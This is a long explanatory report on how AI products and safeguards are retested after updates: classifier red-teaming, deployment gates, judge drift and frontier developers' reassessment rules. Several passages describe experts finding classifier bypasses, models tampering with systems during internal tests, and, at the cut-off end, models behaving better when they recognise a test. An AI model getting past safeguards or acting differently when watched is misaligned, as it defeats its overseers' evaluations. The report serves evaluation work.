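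In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it to block fewer harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after the change. The paper says only that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of that content than the old version did.

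Customers of hosted classifiers may get even less information. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* says that an upgrade on 20 July 2026 improved accuracy and reduced false positives, but gives no figures. A customer would have to rescore its own conversations to find out whether the same is true for its product.

Sangfor ships an update if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. This rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could accumulate over several updates. In this case, the score on the first new threat fell only slightly, from 96.7% when Sangfor added it to 96.2% five updates later.

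### Why stored attacks become less useful

Developers collect attacks that got past a safeguard, train the next version to block them and test it on the same collection. The score rises, but part of the gain may come from recognizing those examples. Even if they never train on the collection, they may keep changing the classifier until it scores well. Attackers also look for whatever the classifier still misses, so the stored attacks become less and less like new ones.

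The original Sangfor classifier had an F1 score of 86% on Aegis, a public safety benchmark, but only 22% on a kind of political misinformation that had begun to appear in its traffic. Ming and colleagues also tested the updated classifier on attacks reproduced from three published papers. It scored one to five points lower on these than on the company's own examples of the same styles. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, and that the company's test sets slightly overstated it.

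The choice of attack can affect the results of a safeguard test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the strongest safeguard cut one attack's success rate to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with far less computation.

It helps to reserve some attacks for testing and keep them out of development. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by people whose work was not in the training data, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) recommends labeling fresh examples whenever monitoring raises an alarm, then scoring the proposed update on data not used to build it. But reserved examples also become less reliable as a test if a team consults them before every release.

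Even with new attacks, a large group of paid testers can miss serious weaknesses. None of the 569,000 attempts on the third system in the table produced a technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program found techniques that worked across most questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Some updates don't need new attacks. If the shop only lowers the threshold, the classifier still blocks everything it blocked before, so it just needs to measure the additional wrongful blocks and test what happens after them. Fresh expert testing makes more sense when:

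- the developer loosens the classifier or changes what it covers
- the classifier works in a new way, such as reading different text or using a different underlying model
- the protected model complies with more harmful requests or could do more damage when it does
- somebody reports a bypass, since a fix for one technique may not stop similar ones
- the classifier blocks every stored attack, so the collection can no longer distinguish a good version from a better one

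Testing Anthropic's final system took an estimated 1,736 hours. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, that would cost about $174,000. This may be reasonable for a safeguard against weapons of mass destruction but not for one meant mainly to block abusive messages.

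## How do continuous evaluation pipelines decide whether a change ships?

A continuous evaluation pipeline puts every change through the same series of tests, before and after customers receive it. The cheapest tests usually run first, so a badly broken change fails before the expensive ones run. The pipeline also has one or more deployment gates, which are rules that block a release unless the results meet stated limits.

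Suppose a developer at the shop adds a line to the system prompt that instructs the assistant to offer store credit before a refund. The change might go through these stages:

| Stage | What the shop measures | Who can stop the change | A fault that first shows up here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record | Which components differ from the live product | The reviewer | A second, accidental change |
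| Fixed checks | Formats, forbidden phrases, connections between components | The automated system | Code that can't read the new credit request |
| Selected subset | Mandatory scenarios and a small sample of the rest | The automated system | Credit for somebody else's order |
| Full retest | Every scenario, reported by slice | The release manager | Credit offers to customers who only asked about a delivery |
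| Gradual rollout | Complaints and requests for a human, from real customers | The engineer on duty, or an automatic limit | Customers who resent an offer that the tests judged correct |
| Monitoring | The same measures over months | The engineer on duty | A provider's unannounced update |

### Before the release

The version record lists the exact model, prompt, tool descriptions, retrieval index, code and classifier settings. It should also include the test suite, the LLM judge and the judge's prompt, because changing any of these can change the score. A reviewer can compare the new record with the live one to see whether the update contains anything besides the intended change. Such a comparison might have caught the problem in xAI's July 2025 update to Grok, which brought back instructions that the company had stopped using.

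The fixed checks use ordinary code, so they cost almost nothing and give the same verdict every time. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that an IT consultancy uses to assess assistants that answer from its clients' documents. Its fixed checks include whether the assistant gave an answer, retrieved the expected sources and avoided forbidden phrases. The shop then runs the subset of mandatory and representative scenarios described earlier, which costs about $30.

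A full retest of a support assistant needs somebody to play the customer. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE* how Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, does this with 559 simulated cases. A language model plays the customer and knows only what a real customer would have seen. A separate simulator holds the order records and changes them only when the agent calls a tool or time passes. A case passes if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the records in the right state, so an agent that says it has issued a refund without issuing it fails.

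A separate inspection then checks the same conversations for bad decisions and poor service. Both measurements are necessary. One experimental version had bad cases in only 1.88% of conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace, so it would have passed a gate that limited only bad cases. But it achieved that rate by handing customers over to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

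Keeta's gate averages the two results, and a new version must score at least as high as the one it replaces. In the latest version, the pass rate fell by 1.07 points, but the rate of bad cases fell by 2.14 points, so the average rose. That may have been a good trade, but the same rule would also allow a version that handled refunds much worse if its replies were polite enough elsewhere to make up the difference.

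### Writing the gate

The shop can avoid this by setting separate limits and agreeing on them before anyone sees the results:

| Limit | Rule | If the change misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | Over all 500 scenarios, the shop is 95% confident that the pass rate has fallen by less than five points | Hold until a person decides |
| Refund slice | Among 100 refund scenarios, losses exceed gains by no more than four | Rerun both versions, and block if it happens again |
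| Never-fail scenarios | All 20 mandatory scenarios pass ten runs out of ten | Block |
| Missing results | Every run has a valid grade | Hold and rerun |

If 10% of results flip by chance, an assistant that is no worse than before would meet the first limit about 97% of the time. It would miss the refund limit once about 8% of the time, and twice less than 1% of the time. An assistant with a real ten-point drop in refunds would miss that limit twice about 80% of the time.

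The never-fail limit requires very reliable grading. If the grader wrongly fails one run in 1,000, the 200 mandatory runs have an 18% chance of blocking a good release. Code checks, such as looking for a refund in the test database, are therefore better for these scenarios than an LLM judge.

The last row prevents the common mistake of averaging only the conversations that were scored. If the judge crashes on 40 difficult conversations and the shop averages the other 460, the score may rise. In AGO, missing evidence can never lead to approval. The tool's four possible outcomes are promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Certain failures, such as leaked personal data, always block a release, even if somebody has mistakenly set that check to report only.

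AGO also estimates the chance that a new version is more than three points worse than the old one. In its stricter setting, a chance of 40% sends the release to a person and a chance of 80% blocks it. Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 releases of each kind, with the worse and better versions differing by five points from the old one:

| Scenarios in the suite | Worse version released | Unchanged version held or blocked | Better version released |
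|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 200 | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 scenarios, more than a fifth of the worse versions were released. A simple rule that releases any version scoring no more than three points below the old one released 29.3%, so the extra statistics helped only modestly. AGO's looser setting sometimes did no better than the simple rule. The simulation treated the two versions' results as independent, and comparing them scenario by scenario would probably have caught more.

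Some gates use fixed score thresholds with no allowance for chance. The one in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) releases a version if every measure meets its target, holds it after a narrow miss, and rejects it if any measure falls below a critical threshold, such as 70% of the target (63% for a target of 90%). A 63% threshold may be reasonable for the tone of replies, but it is far too low for refusing to refund a stolen order.

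The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* is a broader plan for healthcare and similar fields. It begins with six kinds of risk:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- privacy and security failures
- bias
- instability after a change
- deliberate misuse

In one evaluation plan, the team puts its most valuable tests into a frozen suite, reruns them after significant changes, and uses the results to decide whether a change can be released. For high-risk uses, the plan adds a shadow deployment, then a limited rollout with stopping rules written in advance. It also suggests that the people who build a feature should not be the ones who approve it.

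The framework grew out of work on a documentation assistant in a clinical research platform. According to the paper, nobody has yet evaluated it across several organizations, so there is no evidence that it reduces defects or incidents. It also prescribes no metrics or thresholds, so a company that follows it still has to decide how many wrong answers should stop a release.

### Gradual rollout

Suppose the store credit line passes the gate, but some customers simply want their money back and find the offer annoying. Complaints rise from 0.5% of sessions to 0.75%. With the earlier formula, a 5% one-sided false alarm rate and 90% power, the shop needs:

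sessions per version = 8.57 × [0.005 × 0.995 + 0.0075 × 0.9925] ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 17,000

If the assistant handles 200,000 sessions a day and 1% of them use the new prompt, the new version gets 2,000 sessions a day, so collecting 17,000 takes eight and a half days.

The shop can test the new version with fewer sessions by comparing it with all the customers still on the old one. Those customers supply nearly 200,000 sessions a day, so the shop knows the old complaint rate almost exactly. The new version then needs only about 8,200 sessions, which takes just over four days. It may still be worth waiting a full week, because weekend customers may differ and some people complain days later.

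A larger rollout gives an answer sooner but exposes more people to the fault, which causes about five extra complaints a day at 1%, 50 at 10% and 500 at full release. A sensible plan might stay at 1% for several days, checking for crashes and other obvious failures in the first few hours, and then move to 10%. The shop should keep each customer on one version, since someone who is offered credit on Monday and a refund on Tuesday will be confused.

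Even a long rollout can miss rare failures. If the new prompt causes one wrongful refund per 10,000 sessions, the first day at 1% has only an 18% chance of including one. The rollout therefore can't replace the mandatory scenarios, which create the dangerous situation on purpose.

Keeta's results show that a higher offline score doesn't guarantee happier customers, so a rollout is necessary even after a good offline test. Its first update raised the combined offline score from 93.3 to 94.4, but customer satisfaction went from 4.6 to 8.0 points below GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues compare each version only with GPT-5.4 in the same period, because the mix of customers, the surrounding software and the company's policies all changed over time. Few customers leave ratings, so the widening gap might be partly chance.

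By the fifth update, satisfaction was 1.7 points higher than with GPT-5.4, with a p-value of 0.47. Jiang and colleagues describe this as parity, but the p-value implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about three points worse to six points better. Keeta might still accept the risk of a small loss in satisfaction, since replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of each service order by 70.5%.

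### Monitoring and rollback

After a full release, the shop no longer has a group of customers on the old version to compare with. If complaints rise in December, the cause could be the assistant or late Christmas deliveries. To keep a comparison group, the shop can leave 1% of customers on the old version for a few more weeks. It can also rerun the mandatory scenarios every night, which would reveal a change in the provider's model even if the shop hadn't changed the product.

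Rollback means restoring the previous version. Keeta keeps its previous model available so it can do this. The safest rollback restores a whole combination from the version record, because an old prompt may never have been tested with a new refund tool. Rollback isn't always possible. The provider may have retired the old model, or the update may have fixed a security hole that a rollback would reopen.

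Rollback also doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. Customers who received store credit still have it, and conversations that began under the new prompt contain promises that the assistant may not keep under the old one. The shop needs a list of affected customers and a plan for contacting them. It should also practice a rollback in advance, since OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

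### When the judge changes

Updating the LLM judge can also change the score. If the shop's score falls from 88% to 84%, the assistant may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, an October 2026 study of models that grade search results, found that the same judge update can raise or lower agreement with human grades, depending on the prompt. On one test set, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% under a simple prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under a detailed rubric.

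The study also examined why newer Gemini Flash models gave some wrong grades where older ones had been right. Under the simple prompt, 31.3% of these errors came from giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. Under the rubric, the final grade contradicted the model's own sound reasoning in 18.3% of the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models studied, classified the errors, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. They recommend checking a judge against human grades after every update.

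The simplest remedy is to save the product's old outputs and have the new judge grade them again. In an invented example:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old assistant's replies** | 88% | 83% |
| **New assistant's replies** | Not graded | 84% |

When the same judge grades both assistants, the new one scores one point higher, even though comparing 88% with 84% suggests a four-point loss. Regrading 500 replies at two cents each costs the shop about $10.

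Regrading makes the comparison fair, but the new judge may still be inaccurate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three judges the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount couldn't correct its scores.

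Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. If a team used a judge like this to regrade its product's replies, any two versions would probably tie, even if one were worse. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem. The same model could tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a team has to test a judge on the task it will grade.

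Zhang and Yang suggest that before a team adopts a new judge, it should use about 200 judge calls to score examples of known quality. If more than half of the scores are identical, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than it does when one judge grades everything twice, the team should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If all the scores have only shifted up or down, the team can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two more pairs of judges. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check indicated stricter scoring, which a larger sample confirmed.

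A larger or newer judge may bring no benefit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that moving up one size brought a reliable gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion.

A weak judge can also look competent. In tests of AGO on 1,200 answers, GPT-4.1 nano formatted every grade correctly but scored only 0.60 at spotting answers that their sources didn't support (guessing scores 0.5). GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts. Zeloni and colleagues therefore want at least 100 human-graded cases from the client's own field before a judge's score can block a release, and they start again whenever the judge changes.

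If a provider updates the judge without notice, the team won't know it needs to regrade anything. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of examples that already have human grades. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In all 60 trials that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change and never attributed it to the product.

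Li also tested a common alternative, running an ordinary significance test on recent scores whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed. Li's own method accounts for the repeated checks, as Wald's test does. But if the product and the judge both seem to change at about the same time, Li's method attributes the change to the judge, so the team should regrade old outputs before dismissing the alarm.

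### Keeping the test suite useful

A test suite becomes stale when the policies or the customers change. Keeta generates its simulated cases from its written policies and regenerates them whenever a policy changes. It then freezes the new set so that every candidate runs on the same cases. Results from two editions of the suite aren't comparable, so the live version has to run on the new cases too.

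The same applies when a team adds scenarios from recent failures, which is a good way to keep a suite up to date. Suppose the assistant passes 450 of 500 scenarios and the shop adds 50 that it currently fails. The pass rate drops from 90% to 82%, although the product hasn't changed.

Test suites also tend to include a larger share of dangerous and unusual requests than customers send, so the average score is a poor guide to performance on an ordinary day. AGO lets users weight each group of scenarios by its share of real traffic, which gives a better estimate of what customers experience. The shop would need to update those weights as demand changes.

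A suite is saturated when the product passes nearly everything in it. Saturation is a serious problem for measuring improvement, because two very good models will get the same score. It matters less for regression testing, where the failure of a scenario that has always passed is a clear signal. The shop can keep these scenarios, run some of them less often if they aren't on the mandatory list, and add harder ones for choosing between models.

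The third problem is that developers can tune the product to the test, as Tursio risked doing when it rewrote its prompts until every test passed. The shop could hide 100 scenarios from its developers and use them only in full retests. If the assistant passes 96% of the visible scenarios but only 88% of the hidden ones, the gap is probably not due to chance, assuming the two groups are equally hard.

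Keeta never trains its model on its test cases, which removes the most direct form of this problem. But Jiang and colleagues compared several training methods on the same 559 cases and deployed the one that did best overall. Because of the winner's curse, that method's offline score is probably a little too high. A fresh set of cases would give a fairer estimate.

### How many teams test this way

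Most open-source agent projects have tests, but far fewer test what the model does. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub:

| Type of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 49.7% |
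| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 5.1% |

These figures count tests in a project's files. Developers may not run them before every release, and companies may keep other tests private. Kim's study of retired models also found few mentions of evaluation in commit messages.

A large test suite can still miss important code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) studied well-known agents such as Aider, SWE-agent and Browser Use. It found that their tests did little to check the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs, and were poor at detecting bugs there. One of the agents, GPT Researcher, has 47 tests for about 31,000 lines of code.

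Companies report similar gaps. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Developers did the testing as a side task at 70.4% of them, while 25.9% had no explicit criteria for judging the results and 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

People still do much of the checking. In a survey of practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on human review, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on fixed rules, and many used more than one method. In the follow-up interviews, every team with an LLM judge also had people check some of its verdicts. Some teams sent experts the judge's least confident grades and a random sample of the confident ones. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client based on feedback.

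## Which updates do frontier developers test afresh for serious risks?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also test for dangers that an online shop would not. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack (dangerous capabilities), whether it tends to deceive people or get around restrictions (harmful tendencies), and whether the safeguards around it work. Some of these tests take experts many hours, so developers don't repeat all of them after every update.

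An update could pass every deployment gate and still need a new assessment for dangerous capabilities. Ordinary regression tests are designed to catch declines in performance, but improvements can also create risk, since a model that has become better at biology may also be more useful to someone making a weapon.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish rules for when they repeat their assessments of serious risks. The rules cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives the example of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably not have triggered a new assessment under any of the three companies' rules.

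### Anthropic's numerical triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The three-month rule was for improvements that take little extra computing, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

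In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had made the tests better, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushing. It also admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

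The next versions, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-related subjects, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small updates added up. Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5. Three updates multiply it by about 3.4 and four by about 5.1, so the fourth triggers an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, no update of that size would have triggered one.

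### Anthropic's current rules

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped these numbers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which doesn't coincide with releases and covers all its public models and some internal ones. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed the report's analysis.

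Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic now compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the test results published with a model) or elsewhere. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of all the models it has analyzed.

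The new comparison could let small updates add up unnoticed more easily. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A. Model B is slightly more capable than A, and its system card includes a brief analysis of its risks. Model C is slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.0, the developer would compare C with A, but under version 3.4 it may compare C with B and find the difference too small to require a separate analysis. The next Risk Report should cover C, but that could be months later.

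The old numbers were based on effective compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do and which outsiders usually can't check. But staff under pressure to release a model would have found a fourfold increase harder to reinterpret than the word "significantly".

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons to be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This fixed minimum avoids the weakness in Sangfor's rule, which compares each classifier only with the one before. Anthropic also promises to keep protection equally or more robust over time, but the policy doesn't specify a test for comparing versions. If safeguards change from those in a Risk Report, Anthropic has to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report, but it doesn't have to repeat a particular test.

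### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI last revised the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, in April 2025. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covers existing models when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys them, such as a major new feature, means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

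The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report if the basis for accepting them "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- further training has materially changed the model's capabilities
- new uses, or integrations with OpenAI's other systems, have materially increased the risk
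- a serious incident has occurred

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. If the planned release falls through, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did, the old report could stay in place.

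OpenAI needs some evidence to decide whether capabilities have materially changed. It says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations after releasing an updated model, or when it has reason to think the risks have changed. This is like running a subset of the tests before deciding on a full retest. It is a sensible first step, but the framework doesn't require it or specify how large a change the lighter tests must be able to detect.

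### Reviews before wider use

OpenAI also reviews models before more people start using them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same model can therefore need two reviews even if nobody retrains it in between.

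At OpenAI, moving a model from research to internal use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions, and replays records of employees' work with Codex to see how the model behaves in realistic tasks. Before a public release, it runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from internal monitoring, in case the model's behavior has changed. Outside organizations also test the most capable models.

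OpenAI eventually wants a safety case for each frontier training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and calls them an "aspirational north star".

A good safety case would make it easier to decide what to retest, because it would connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Suppose one claim is that a model can't send data out of the company because it has no internet access. Giving the model a browser would make that claim false, and the developer would have to reconsider every conclusion that depends on it, but test results on the model's knowledge of chemistry might still be valid. The *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for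 accepting a risk might no longer hold.

### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also used numerical triggers. It aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version relies more on judgment. It calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

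Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability, below the level at which the model would need stronger protection. The gap is a safety margin for progress between rounds of tests. This is a sensible way to allow for small updates only if the company can predict how much a model might improve before the next round.

### Which events trigger a new assessment?

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and staged reviews.

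| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| More capability | Separate analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed | Updated report if capabilities "materially change" |
| More compute | No numerical trigger since February 2026 | No numerical trigger for a repeat assessment |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every three to six months | Decision every six months on whether to update |
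| Wider access | Analysis within 30 days for some internal models | Safety review before internal use and again before public release |
| New tools | No separate trigger | Updated report if an integration materially increases risk |
| Altered safeguards | Noteworthy changes reported, usually in the next Risk Report | Safeguards reviewed before each wider stage of use |
| Incident | No separate trigger | Updated report if a serious incident undermines the earlier conclusion |

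Nearly all the triggers depend on whether the company itself judges a change to be significant, material or serious. The main exceptions are Anthropic's reporting schedule, OpenAI's six-month check and its reviews before wider use.

An incident can still affect the conclusions of Anthropic's next Risk Report. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for one group of risks, including models tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

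### A new prompt, tool or internet connection

Giving an unchanged model internet access might count under OpenAI's rules as an integration that materially increases risk, or as a significant change in deployment. Anthropic's rules for separate analyses concern new or more capable models, so they don't clearly cover this change.

But some of Anthropic's risk thresholds depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. One threshold in version 3.0 concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could cross that threshold if Anthropic's staff gave it enough permissions. Anthropic would then have to discuss this in a Risk Report, though possibly not until the next one.

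There is some evidence that OpenAI assesses products with new tools. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists Operator and deep research among the releases that came with published findings. Operator controls a web browser, and deep research searches the web and writes reports. But both used specially trained models, so they don't show whether OpenAI would do a new assessment if it only added a tool.

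None of the three companies names a new system prompt as a trigger. This is reasonable for most edits, since a change of tone is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But a prompt can also be part of a safeguard. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic said it could adjust the model's prompt to reinforce the safety rules if it couldn't immediately fix a new way around its safeguards. If someone later deleted that text because it looked redundant, the gap could reopen, so the developer should treat the deletion as a change to a safeguard and run the old attacks again.

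GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes a way to catch changes between releases. Independent evaluators would have much the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. They would continuously assess how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions those agents have and how well aligned its models are, and would publish a report at least every quarter. They would be much more likely than outside testers to notice that an old model had new permissions. Company leaders have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

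### What developers did for minor releases

Three releases from 2025 show how differently developers treat smaller updates. Anthropic published a short addition to an earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.1. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 at launch.

| Release | Tests run again | Carried over | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Automated tests of dangerous capabilities, and some tests of safeguards and behavior | The level of protection chosen for Claude Opus 4 | Neither numerical trigger met since Claude Opus 4 |
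| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Standard safety tests, plus new ones on mental health and emotional reliance | Most of the safeguards described for GPT-5, and its classification as highly capable in biology | Safeguards largely the same as for GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None published in a system card at launch | Not stated | Not a frontier model, according to OpenAI |

Anthropic's policy did not require any dangerous-capability tests for Opus 4.1, but the company ran the automated ones, which are easier to repeat. This seems a good compromise, because a large jump in the automated scores would have been a reason to run the other tests.

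OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 works better for some risks than for others. If a stronger model was already found too weak to help much with a biological weapon, a weaker one probably is too. But a weaker model can still be easier to trick into giving harmful answers, or more inclined to deceive people, and it is hard to predict either from how capable the model is.

More recently, Anthropic has assessed similar models together, which its policy allows if it justifies the grouping. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, analyzes high-stakes misalignment mainly in Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. That analysis takes up about 60 pages, while the section on other models takes up about one. The report also cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It adds evidence from tests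 of the newer models, which is important because a new training process could introduce a problem that earlier models didn't have.

### Is it reasonable to carry results over?

Repeating the $174,000 expert test of Anthropic's classifier system every month would cost around $2.1 million a year. A frontier developer could probably afford that, but it might struggle to find enough good testers.

Automation could weaken this argument. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company's internal method for finding ways past its classifiers had met the goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty program. The comparison covered its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If an automated system is that good, Anthropic could run it after every classifier update. The method is less helpful for other risks,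 and Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

A long assessment could delay a security fix, but a deadline can make the tests worse, as Anthropic argued when it extended its own deadline from three months to six. One answer is a minimum testing period with an exception for emergencies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at ten days and perhaps increasing this to 90. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early.

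The proposal would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up. But annawang considers starting the wait with an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one. Someone would then have to decide how similar is enough, which is the same problem as deciding when to carry a result over.

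The GPT upgrades described earlier left most results unchanged, so rerunning every dangerous-capability test after a minor update would probably give the same answers. This is the best argument for reusing earlier results, but it holds for only one update at a time, because small changes can add up. Each of the three changes to the model behind OpenAI's "chat-latest" name might have been small enough to ignore, even if the first and last models differ substantially.

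Developers can account for changes that build up over several releases by comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment, and by setting a maximum time between full assessments. They could still skip most tests after most updates. A fixed baseline is more useful than a more precise definition of "significant", because even a good definition fails if each model is compared only with the release before it.

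**Better tools and techniques.** A test result can become out of date even if the model never changes, because people may find better ways to prompt it or write better scaffolding (the code that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". More testing can also change the conclusion quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did.

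A developer can respond by leaving a safety margin. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If a model already has the protections for the higher level, testing those protections is more useful than repeating the capability test, which is less urgent because a higher score might not change anything. A better technique is a good reason to retest a model that is just below a threshold.

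A result for a model with its safeguards may not apply after either changes, so the two need to be tested together. It also may not apply elsewhere in the same company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In the August report, Anthropic downgraded its conclusion from February.

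This case is a strong reason not to assume that a safeguard works everywhere because it worked in a test. But retesting the public product more often would not have found the gap, which was in a separate setting. The company needed a list of every place where people used its models, and an automatic check that the classifiers were on in each one. That would take much less work than another expert assessment.

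### When a model recognizes the test

Repeating a test doesn't always give a fair comparison. A newer model may be better at detecting when it is being tested, and may behave better when it does. Its score would then improve even if its behavior in real use stayed the same.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in a certain share of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. Then:

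measured rate = rate in situations it takes to be real × (1 − share of tests it recognizes)

In an invented example, the new version is worse but looks better:

| | Rate in real situations | Tests recognized | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
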